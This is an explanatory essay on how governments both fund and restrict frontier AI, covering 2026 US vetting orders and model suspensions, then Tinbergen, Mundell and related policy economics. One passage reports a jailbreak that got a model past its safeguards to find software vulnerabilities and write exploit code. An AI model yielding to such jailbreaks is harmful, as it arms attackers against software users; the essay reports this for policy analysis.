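# Policy instruments and goals when states both fund and restrict frontier AI

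## How states fund and restrict frontier AI at the same time

Several governments now fund and restrict advanced artificial intelligence in the same year, sometimes in the same law. They buy supercomputers and pay for research to speed up AI progress and stay ahead of other countries. They also test models, hold back releases and put legal duties on developers, because the same systems can help people break into computers and might, in the worst case, escape human control. Economists have long studied whether a government can achieve several goals at once and how many policy tools it needs, and AI has made the question pressing again.

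### The United States in June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to a small group of large companies and banks. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. President Trump, who had repealed many of his predecessor's AI rules within hours of returning to office, planned to sign an order on 21 May on vetting such models, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead.

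On 2 June the president signed a version after all, without a ceremony. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), usually cited as Executive Order 14409. Under its third section, security agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and a clause says the section does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order also offers help by directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and the budget office to look for grant money for people building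 AI tools that detect them.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, meant for everyone, has filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and only vetted defenders could use it. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The directive was based on export controls, which normally govern sales of weapons technology and advanced chips abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

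The trigger was a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, its own and competitors', and found that they could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it argued that recalling a product over so narrow a flaw would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases in the industry. (It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process laid down in law.)

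Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak. The government had not disclosed the directive when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

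To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

By then a second company was holding back a model. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. It was the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said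 such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Government testers then spent more time with the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July. A source told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given permission, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

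The argument over the word "voluntary" has continued. The administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a Chinese account of the White House's meeting with the companies. Gao also quoted the analyst Jessica Ji, who called the arrangement a system of soft compliance because a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national-security risk in its model. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), likewise called the framework voluntary in name only.

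Others worry less about compulsion than about oversight of the NSA. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity wrote to Trump to ask that the framework be published, partly because a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The administration has since added a voluntary accord with the leading companies (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

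### Goals, instruments and two kinds of "ahead"

A *goal*, or target, is an outcome a government wants, stated precisely enough to tell whether the government has reached it. An *instrument* is something a government sets directly, such as a subsidy, a tax, a licence or a legal limit. The Commerce Department's directive was an instrument. Security is at best a goal, because officials can only try to bring it about by setting other things. Trump's order contains few goals in this sense. He writes of "global AI dominance" and of rapidly deploying the best and most secure technology, but gives no figure or date for either.

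*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The few companies that build them are often called "frontier labs". Their main physical input is *compute*: the chips, data centres and electricity used to build and run AI systems. *Capability research*, which makes those systems more powerful, competes for compute with *safety research*, which makes them less likely to cause harm. For example, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia chip on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, computing time that it could have used to make the model stronger.

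An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Suppose a company releases a model early and a criminal uses it to rob a bank's customers. The company keeps the revenue while the bank and its customers bear much of the loss, so the company has too little reason to wait. Safety research, by contrast, often benefits others. A lab that publishes a better way of catching jailbreaks helps all its competitors but earns little from doing so, and will probably do less of this research than the public would like. Economists propose government action for both problems, with a restriction or charge on early release and a subsidy for safety research.

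Three goals recur below. *Safety* is a low probability that AI systems cause severe harm, including loss of human control over them. The June measures addressed one of these risks, hacking. *Speed* is how fast a country's AI capabilities advance, in absolute terms. *Competitiveness* is a country's position relative to its rivals, so one country's gain is another's loss.

A country's AI capability and its lead over a rival can easily grow at different rates, though politicians often treat them as the same goal. If capability had a simple score, and the home country's score rose by 10 points a year while a rival's rose by 8, the home country's lead would grow by 2 points a year.

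- If both countries slow down by 3 points, to 7 and 5, the home country loses speed and its lead still grows by 2.
- If only the home country slows down, to 7 against 8, it loses the same speed and its lead shrinks by 1 point a year.
- If the home country pays for research that the rival can copy, and both speed up by 2 points, to 12 and 10, it gains speed and nothing in relative terms.

A restriction that makes a country lose its lead when it acts alone may not reduce that lead at all when its rival adopts the same restriction. A subsidy can speed up a country's AI development without making the country more competitive.

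American officials mostly state the relative goal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a June memorandum about military AI promises "technological overmatch against every adversary", which depends on adversaries' progress as well as America's. Reactions to the Anthropic directive show that the same instrument can look better or worse depending on the goal. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quoted critics who judged the directive by its effect on competitiveness. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who called the measure "cartoonish", speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome it anyway because it could slow AI development.

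### Five governments side by side

Governments besides the United States also fund and restrict frontier AI at the same time. The table gives each government's main funding tool and main restriction, with the date of the announcement or law where one applies.

| | Main funding tool | Main restriction | Stated goals | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission, AI for science: over $5 billion in commitments (July 2026) | Voluntary government access before release; export controls, as in June 2026 | Funding: scientific progress and AI leadership. Restriction: national security | No single body; the National Cyber Director, Treasury and Commerce lead jointly |
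| European Union | InvestAI: aim of mobilising €200 billion, with €20 billion for very large data centres (February 2025) | AI Act: duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; later dates for "high-risk" uses | Funding: competitiveness. Restriction: health, safety and fundamental rights | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030 (July 2025) | Voluntary model testing by the AI Security Institute | Funding: growth. Restriction: security | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
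| China | State-backed AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan (January 2025) | Security assessment and registration of public generative AI services, since August 2023 | Funding: industrial strength and self-reliance. Restriction: security and social order | Cyberspace Administration for the restriction; planning and industry ministries for support |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Funding: a place among the top three AI powers. Restriction: safety and trust | Ministry of Science and ICT |

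The sums are hard to compare. The European figure is a target for public and private money together, and the Korean one is a budget line for a single year. The American figure, from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), covers research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies. It is doubtful how much of that money is new. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress traced most of the money in an earlier round, which included $320 million in awards and a $294 million call for applications, to the Energy Department's regular budget. Scientific American (2026) reported that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

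Congress may also disagree with the president about what to fund. In its 2027 budget request, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories and proposed moving $1.2 billion into a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. The House spending bill included no money for that office, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

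Europe's restriction is the most detailed of the five, and its timetable has changed. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them dates from August 2026. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due the same month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission presented the delay as a way to cut burdens on European firms, so the EU loosened a safety instrument out of concern for competitiveness.

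South Korea promotes and regulates AI through a single statute, the AI Basic Act. The act gives the government a mandate to support research, data centres and training, and it requires labels on AI-generated content and risk management for models trained with very large amounts of compute. The science ministry administers both parts and has promised not to levy fines for at least the first year, so for now the act promotes AI more strongly than it restricts it.

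### The question

A government that wants speed, safety and competitiveness has to decide whether each goal needs its own policy instrument or whether fewer, better-designed instruments can serve several goals. Six answers have serious defenders.

Some would give each goal its own instrument and agency, so that the people who fund progress don't also judge its dangers. Others would use one instrument for both goals, giving public money, compute, land or permits only to developers who meet safety requirements, although private companies pay for most compute themselves. Advocates of differential development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Mission-oriented funders would organise public money around one concrete goal with a deadline and leave the choice of solution open. Supporters of pace limits want rules that directly limit how fast capabilities advance.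 Those who put growth first, as the Trump administration did in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, see leadership in AI as the main goal and most restrictions as obstacles to it.

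## Tinbergen's rule on targets and instruments

*On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), by Jan Tinbergen, gives a precise answer, under some strong assumptions, to the question of how many instruments a government needs. Tinbergen was a Dutch economist who had trained as a physicist. He built the first statistical model of a whole national economy, became the first director of the Dutch planning bureau in 1945 and shared the first Nobel prize in economics in 1969.

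*Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) starts with the outcomes a policy-maker wants and solves for the instrument settings that would produce them. Economists usually work in the other direction, from a policy to its consequences, such as how many jobs a tax cut will create. Tinbergen's approach makes policy a problem in algebra, and his rule is a condition for that problem to have a solution.

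### The rank condition

Call the targets y and the instruments x. Tinbergen assumed that the targets depend on the instruments in a linear way:

y = Bx + c

The term c is what would happen to the targets if the government did nothing. B is a table with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Each entry is the change in one target when the government applies one more unit of one instrument. Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, used different letters for the same equation and described the entries as the effectiveness of each instrument for each variable.

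A government can hit any set of target values if and only if the *rank* of B equals the number of targets. The rank is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, every column that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. If one tax has the same effects as another but three times as strong, the second tax adds a column to B without raising its rank.

Two targets can be plotted on a graph, one on each axis. Each instrument moves the economy forwards or backwards along a line. Two instruments together can move it to any point on the graph, unless both move it along the same line, in which case it stays on that line.

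The familiar version of Tinbergen's rule requires at least as many instruments as targets. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) call this the necessary condition in *The theory of economic policy*. The instruments must also be independent, because a government can have enough of them and still be unable to produce separate effects.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose a government scores speed and safety in points and measures both from where they would be without any policy, so that c is zero. It has two instruments. Each unit of a compute subsidy raises speed by 2 points and lowers safety by 1, because companies with more chips build riskier systems sooner. Each unit of a safety requirement, say a longer list of tests before release, lowers speed by 1 and raises safety by 3. With *a* units of the subsidy and *b* units of the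 requirement:

speed = 2a − b

safety = −a + 3b

The government wants speed to rise by 3 and safety by 1. The only settings that achieve this are 2 units of subsidy and 1 unit of requirement. Speed then rises by 4 − 1 = 3, and safety by −2 + 3 = 1.

With the subsidy alone, the government can't meet both targets. It could meet its speed target by applying 1.5 units, but safety would end up at −1.5. It could instead meet the safety target by taking compute away, but it would lose 2 points of speed.

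If each unit of the requirement instead lowered speed by 4 and raised safety by 2, it would exactly undo two units of the subsidy. The government would still have two instruments, but any combination that raised speed by 2 points would lower safety by 1 point. The rank of B would drop to one, and the government could not achieve speed +3 with safety +1. In Tinbergen's terms, the policy would be inconsistent. If the government wanted speed +4 and safety −2, infinitely many combinations would work, including 2 units of subsidy alone and 4 units of subsidy with 1 of the requirement. Tinbergen called such a policy indeterminate.

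Instruments can also be formally independent but nearly useless in practice. If each unit of the requirement lowers speed by 2 and raises safety by 1.1, the rank is two and a solution exists, but it takes 26.5 units of subsidy and 25 of the requirement, which is more of each than any government could apply.

| Effect of one unit of the requirement | Subsidy needed | Requirement needed |
|---|---|---|
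| Speed −1, safety +3 | 2 units | 1 unit |
| Speed −2, safety +1.1 | 26.5 units | 25 units |
| Speed −4, safety +2 | no solution | no solution |

The settings in the middle row are expensive and also sensitive to small errors in the estimated effects. If the requirement's true effect on safety were 1.0 instead of 1.1, a government using those settings would get a safety score of −1.5 when it expected +1. An error of the same size in the first row would lower the score by only 0.1.

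The rows differ in how much the requirement improves safety apart from slowing companies down. The subsidy's effects imply that each added point of speed reduces safety by half a point. A rule that only delayed companies would therefore gain half a point of safety for each point of speed lost, as in the last row. In the middle row, only 0.1 of the 1.1 points of safety gained comes from anything other than delay, compared with 2.5 of the 3 points in the first row.

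A government with two instruments, spending and the money supply, still can't steer output and inflation separately if both instruments affect inflation only through total demand. HET Website's *The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance* calls this the "common funnel" problem. For AI, the funnel would be pace. A rule that makes developers fit a working filter, like the one Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back, probably improves safety for reasons other than delay. Switching the model off for everyone, as happened in June, was closer to pure delay. People who think safety comes almost entirely from going slower and people who think it comes mostly from better engineering are in effect disagreeing about the rank of B. Adding more instruments will not settle that disagreement if they all work through pace.

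### Targets that can bend

Tinbergen's targets are fixed values, so a government either hits them or fails. That leaves it without guidance in the most common situation, when it has fewer independent instruments than goals. Theil dropped the fixed values and instead asked the policy-maker to rate how bad various misses would be. The government then picks the instrument settings that rate best, and a best choice nearly always exists, even if none of the options is good.

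The simplest scale adds up the squares of the misses, so a miss of 2 points counts four times as much as a miss of 1. If the government uses only the subsidy, with the original effects and targets, 1.5 units hits the speed target exactly and misses the safety target by 2.5, for a total of 6.25. The lowest possible total is 5, at 1 unit, where speed is +2 and safety is −1, so the misses are 1 and 2. This choice misses both targets, which would look like two failures under the fixed approach.

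The best subsidy depends on how the government weights its goals. If it counts each squared safety miss four times as heavily as a speed miss, the best subsidy falls to a quarter of a unit. At six times, it falls to zero, and beyond that the government should take compute away. Two officials could therefore agree on every number in B and still disagree about whether to subsidise data centres. An observer could easily mistake their disagreement for a dispute about facts.

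The safety requirement does even worse on its own. On the equal-weights scale, the best amount of it is zero, because it reduces speed too much for each point of safety it adds. But when the government also has the subsidy, it needs a full unit of the requirement to hit both targets. Assessing an instrument by itself, as impact assessments often do, can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether to include it.

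Theil also let governments rate the instruments themselves. A government that dislikes high taxes or intrusive inspections for their own sake can include that dislike in its scale, together with the misses. This avoids the absurd solution in the middle row of the table, since nobody would rate 25 units of regulation as having no drawbacks.

Other limits are firmer. Governments cannot set some instruments below zero, and legislatures cap others. Suppose Congress caps the subsidy at 1.5 units in the original example. The government will set the subsidy at the cap. It still has two instruments in law, but it can now adjust only the requirement. The best it can do is set the requirement at 0.75, which gives speed of 2.25 and safety of 0.75, both below target. It would have to find a third instrument or give up one of the targets.

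Flexible targets suit AI policy better than fixed ones, if only because officials rarely set numerical goals. But flexible targets require someone to state the trade-off between speed and safety, and politicians are even less willing to do that than to name a figure.

### Uncertain effects

The analysis so far assumes that the government knows B and c exactly, but in practice it won't. Theil could at least draw on the 27-equation model behind the Dutch government's annual plan for 1955. When he compared the planning bureau's forecasts for 1949 to 1955 with what happened, the predicted changes averaged about 70% of the actual ones. Most of the error came from things outside the government's control, such as export demand. A similar model for AI would be hard to estimate, because there are only a few years of data and each new generation of AI models changes what a unit of compute can do.

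Uncertainty about c and uncertainty about B call for different responses, and uncertainty about c is easier to handle. If the government is unsure only how fast companies would advance without it, and measures its loss by squared misses, it should act on its best guess, because the random part of the outcome is the same whatever it does. It should still be careful about which forecasts it improves. Theil gave an example in which two forecasting errors of the same size nearly cancel, and correcting just one makes the loss five times as large. So a government that got very good at forecasting capabilities but stayed bad at forecasting risks might conceivably choose worse policies than before.

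Uncertainty about B changes the best policy itself. The classic treatment is Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Suppose the government cares only about speed and wants +3. A unit of subsidy raises speed by 2 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 1, so the effect is often a point or so higher or lower. With 1.5 units the government would be right on average. But the more subsidy it uses, the more it magnifies its own uncertainty. The expected squared miss is the square of the average miss plus the variance, and at 1.5 units that is 0 + 2.25. The formula for the best setting is

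target × average effect ÷ (average effect² + variance)

which comes to 3 × 2 ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.2 units. Speed is then only 2.4 on average, but the expected squared miss falls to 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8. France's central bank, the Banque de France, describes this as taking a little of two risks, a small miss on average and some volatility.

Brainard's second result is that a government should in general use all the instruments it has when their effects are uncertain, even if it has a single target. Suppose the example includes a second instrument, such as faster building permits, with the same average effect on speed and an independent error of the same size. The best policy is now two-thirds of a unit of each, and the expected squared miss drops from 1.8 to 1. The second instrument would be redundant if the effects were certain, but here it reduces risk in the same way that spreading money over several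 shares does for an investor.

Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, instead concluded that a central bank with several tools should rely on the one it understands best and turn to the others only when it has used that one fully. This is close to Brainard's conclusion. In his model, each instrument's share shrinks as its uncertainty grows relative to the others, and if one instrument had no uncertainty, the government would use only that one. Williams's advice seems the better guide where a government has one tool with a long record and several untried ones, but most AI policy tools are untried.

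Brainard's caution is also easy to misuse. It is a reason to apply any uncertain instrument less, whether a safety rule or a subsidy. Williams found that the best policy still responds strongly to shocks, so caution does not mean doing nothing. Penalizing squared misses from a target also treats too much safety as just as bad as an equal shortfall, which hardly anyone believes about severe harm.

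According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), the usual advice to act cautiously under uncertainty applies when policymakers are mainly unsure how well a policy works. If they are mainly unsure how long a problem will persist when left alone, stronger action may be best, because a policy miss that persists adds to the losses in every later period. This gives anyone who fears that early mistakes with AI will be hard to reverse a reason to act more forcefully under uncertainty.

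The analysis so far assumes that B stays fixed when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that it does not, because companies and workers form expectations about policy and change their behaviour, so the measured effects of past policies are a poor guide to the effects of future ones. A developer that expects a licensing law next year may rush its next release out this year, in which case the announcement alone would lower safety. Many economists took Lucas's argument as fatal to Tinbergen's approach. Acocella and colleagues think that was too quick, since private actors cannot in general cancel out a policy completely and would not want to, and a government can account for their reactions when it makes decisions. Even so, a government can't simply estimate B from past data.

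### Which instrument for which goal

Even when a solution exists, a government may never reach it, because in most governments no single official sets all the instruments together. Each agency watches its own goal and adjusts its own tool. Robert Mundell, then at the International Monetary Fund, studied this case in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962).

He considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and two goals, full employment at home and a balance of payments abroad, meaning that as much money flows in as out. It has two instruments, the interest rate and the government budget. Suppose it has full employment but too much money is leaving, and it uses the budget to fix the outflow and the interest rate to protect jobs. The government raises taxes, people buy fewer imports and the outflow stops, but jobs are now at risk. The central bank then cuts interest rates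 to save jobs, and investors move their money abroad for better returns. The outflow is now larger than at the start, and repeating these steps makes the problem worse.

With the roles swapped, the central bank raises interest rates to stop the outflow and the government cuts taxes to protect jobs. Some outflow returns, but less than before, and each round brings the country closer to both goals. This happens because interest rates affect international flows of money directly as well as through spending at home, so their effect on the external goal is large relative to their effect on jobs. Mundell's principle was to pair each policy with the goal it influences most in this relative sense. An instrument could have the stronger effect on both goals and still be assigned to only one, just as a country that is better at making everything can still gain from specialising.

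The same thing happens in the AI example when one office sets the subsidy to hit the speed target, another sets the requirement to hit the safety target, and each reacts to the other's last move. The subsidy starts at 1.5, the requirement goes to 0.83, the subsidy to 1.92, and the requirement to 0.97, and they soon settle at 2 and 1. Each round closes five-sixths of the remaining gap.

If the offices swap instruments, the speed office controls the safety requirement and the safety office controls the subsidy. Suppose the subsidy starts at 1.9, which is almost right. The speed office sets the requirement at 0.8 to get its 3 points. This leaves safety half a point short, so the safety office cuts the subsidy to 1.4. The cut lowers speed by a full point, and the speed office responds by loosening the requirement to −0.2, which is looser than having no requirement. Safety is now 3 points short.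 Both offices have done their jobs at every step, but the government ends up with less compute and no safety rule.

Correct pairing helps much less when the instruments are nearly alike. With the requirement from the middle row of the table, correctly paired offices would still be more than a unit short of the right subsidy after thirty rounds, and B would surely have changed by then.

Mundell presented his principle as a companion to Tinbergen's rule. Tinbergen's rule is about whether a solution exists and where it lies, and Mundell's principle is about whether agencies that adjust their instruments step by step will reach it. If one authority knew B and controlled both instruments, it could set them to the solution directly, and how instruments were paired with targets would not matter.

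### One tool per goal?

Many people remember the rule as a mixture of the two ideas, in which every goal needs exactly one tool of its own, and this has become the standard version in studies of public policy. *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design* (del Rio and Howlett, 2013) describes it as an often-cited rule that the best ratio of tools to targets is one to one, and traces it to Tinbergen's 1952 book.

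Tinbergen's condition is about the number of independent instruments, and any of them may affect any of the goals. In the worked example, both instruments affect both goals. If the government raises its safety target from 1 to 2 and keeps its speed target the same, it must raise the requirement from 1 unit to 1.4. It must also raise the subsidy from 2 units to 2.2 to make up for the speed lost to the tougher requirement. Someone who thought the subsidy was only for speed would see no reason to change it. Each instrument could be set for one goal alone only if the subsidy had no effect on safety and the requirement had none on speed, and neither is likely in AI policy.

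The one-to-one version is also wrong about how many instruments a government needs. Having more instruments than goals is an advantage under uncertainty, though each extra one costs money to administer. Three goals also don't always need three instruments. If a rival's progress were fixed, each point of speed a country gained would add one point to its lead, so speed and competitiveness would be the same goal. No number of domestic instruments could then deliver 3 more points of speed and 5 more points of lead.

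Tinbergen's own account was more careful than the rule named after him. On page 37 of the book, as del Rio and Howlett quote it, he warned that "A priori there is no guarantee" of equal numbers of targets and instruments. On page 71 he wrote that complicated systems of economic policy "will almost invariably be a mixture of instruments". Del Rio and Howlett complain that later studies ignored these remarks and treated complicated cases as if they were his simplest one. They conclude that the maxim is of little use outside simple circumstances, which is a fair criticism of the one-to-one rule. The criticism does not apply to the rank condition, at least when the effects of instruments simply add up, because the table B already includes interactions between instruments. When the effect of one instrument depends on how strongly the government applies another, B is no longer a fixed table, and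 the condition holds at best for small changes.

He also expected governments to need "supplementary" tools to control the side effects of a main one. A government that cared mainly about safety could describe the compute subsidy in the example as supplementary, because it restores some of the speed that the safety requirement takes away.

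## Separate instruments, run by separate agencies

Tinbergen's rule sets how many independent instruments a government needs, but not which ones to pick. People who want a separate instrument for each goal usually start with the reasons private companies get things wrong without intervention. If there are two different reasons, the government should have two remedies, each aimed at one cause. Economists call this the principle of targeting. It grew out of trade theory in the 1960s, when Jagdish Bhagwati and others argued that a tariff is usually a clumsy way to help a home industry. A tariff also raises the price consumers pay for the industry's products, while a subsidy paid directly to producers gives the same help without raising prices.

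### Two failures, two remedies

The spillovers that discourage companies from doing research are large. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013, from two decades of data on American firms, that research earns society a return of about 55% but earns the firm that pays for it only about 21%. A subsidy can close that gap, but it does nothing about the harm that companies do to outsiders. To reduce that harm, a government can tax the dangerous activity, let victims sue for damages or set a minimum safety standard.

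In 1984, the legal economist Steven Shavell explained when liability lawsuits work better or worse than standards. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own product best. But it fails when a company could not pay for the damage it might cause. A firm with $10 billion in assets has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion accident than a $10 billion one. The risk of severe AI accidents is therefore a reason to favor standards.

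A hypothetical example shows why one instrument is not enough. Five labs sell AI models that occasionally harm outsiders. A new safety technique would cost $10 million to develop, and any lab could copy it. It would prevent $6 million of expected harm at each lab, or $30 million in all. Without any policy, no lab pays for it, since the harm falls on other people. If the government fines every lab the full value of the harm it does, the lab that develops the technique saves $6 million in fines, which still doesn't cover the cost. A fine two-thirds higher than the harm would just about make the research worthwhile, but it would also lead labs to hold back products whose benefits exceed their harm. If the government keeps the fine equal to the harm and adds a research subsidy of a little over $4 million, it gets the technique without discouraging those products. A subsidy alone would have to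 cover the entire $10 million, and the labs would go on selling products that do more harm than good.

Officials also need to know and agree on less under this approach than under Tinbergen's. The office that sets the fine has to estimate harm, and the office that sets the subsidy has to estimate how much of the benefit goes to other companies. Neither has to forecast how fast the whole industry will advance, and politicians don't have to agree on a number for speed or for safety. This is probably the best argument for separate instruments in AI policy, where officials have little data and rarely set numerical goals.

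### What the climate models found

Climate economists have estimated the cost of using only one of the two instruments. In *Environmental and Technology Policies for Climate Mitigation* (2008), Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell modelled the American electricity industry to compare the cost of reaching the same cut in emissions with each of six policies on its own. In their model, companies that burn coal and gas compete with renewable generators, which can cut their costs through research and experience, and some of what they learn leaks to competitors. A price on emissions was the cheapest policy, followed by a limit on emissions per unit of electricity, a tax on fossil power, a required share of renewables, a subsidy for renewables and a subsidy for research, which was the most expensive.

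The instruments rank in this order because a price on emissions rewards every way of cutting them, including switching from coal to gas and using less electricity. A subsidy for renewables rewards only one way, and it makes electricity cheaper, so people use more of it. A research subsidy postpones most of the cuts until the new technology is cheap and misses easy cuts available now. But an emissions price alone cost significantly more than one combined with subsidies for research and learning.

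Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous took a longer view in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, firms use a mixture of clean and dirty inputs, and scientists choose which of the two to improve. Scientists earn more where the market is bigger and the existing technology is better. So if the dirty technology starts ahead they keep improving it, its lead grows, and without intervention the economy eventually ruins the environment. A carbon tax could in principle do two jobs, cutting today's pollution and making clean research pay. The second job takes a much higher tax than the first, however, and people would give up a lot of consumption to pay it. The best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research, which can be temporary if clean inputs are good enough substitutes for dirty ones. (It also includes a subsidy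 for buying machines, because the machine-makers in the model are monopolists and charge too much. That makes three failures and three instruments.)

In a 2009 paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Aghion and colleagues estimated that either a carbon price or a research subsidy would eventually work alone, but at a very high cost. Without the research subsidy, the carbon price would have to be about 15 times higher during the first five years. Without the carbon price, the research subsidy would have to be 115% higher on average over the first ten years.

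Fischer and Newell gave research subsidies a smaller role than Acemoglu and colleagues did, partly because they studied a modest emissions cut in one industry rather than the direction of research over the very long run. Applied to AI, their ranking suggests that governments should not rely on funding safety research alone. That funding would give labs better techniques in a few years but, until then, no new reason to use the precautions they already have.

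The comparison with climate is weaker in one respect, because nobody has a unit for the danger from an AI model that is comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, and power companies can count the tonnes they emit.

### Fines, rewards and taxes for AI

The closest equivalent for AI is Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). In the paper, one company supplies a language model that several competing firms build into their products, such as a travel agency's customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers but not the supplier's. Both can pay for extra safety training. The supplier decides first how much to spend, then each firm bargains with it over the price of access, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell.

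The supplier's training helps every firm, so it has the same spillover problem as research. The supplier gets back only part of the benefit through higher access fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The firms tend to invest more than is best, because each hopes to win business from the others.

Tsoy then compares two options for a regulator. Audits and fines lead companies to invest more in safety and need no public subsidy. They also reduce profits, so some firms may decide not to use AI, and a very strict rule could drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies for safety training raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. A government that cares only about safety might be indifferent between the two, but one that also cares about how fast AI spreads would not be, since fines could slow its spread and subsidies could speed it up.

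Tsoy's equations also show that a policy can easily fail to make a product safer. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training in its product and the supplier's work is worth 60 of them, so each firm adds 40. If auditors force the supplier up to 80, each firm cuts its own contribution to 20, and the product is as safe as before. The industry may still gain, because the supplier now does once what the firms were each doing separately. Only a standard above 100 makes the product safer. Subsidies can fail in the same way. As long as the firms do some of the training themselves, paying the supplier to do more only replaces their work, so the government should pay the firms instead.

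Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that enforcement is perfect and that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The results therefore probably apply better to rude chatbots than to AI models that can break into banks' computer systems.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, instead models competing developers as pairs of teams racing to be the first to dominate a field with AI. A careful team takes precautions, which require money and time. A reckless team skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of losing all its gains in a disaster. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff.

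If the prize for winning is very large, two thresholds for the risk *p* decide what happens. Two reckless teams reach the prize *s* times as fast as two careful ones but lose it with probability *p*. Teams are therefore better off as a group if everyone is careful whenever (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. It takes a much higher risk to deter individual teams. A reckless team takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from a reckless one, for a total of 1.5 prizes across the two cases. A careful team gets half a prize against another careful team and nothing against a reckless one. Recklessness is therefore the better choice unless 1.5 × (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 0.5, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, teams end up reckless even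 though they would all do better if everyone were careful.

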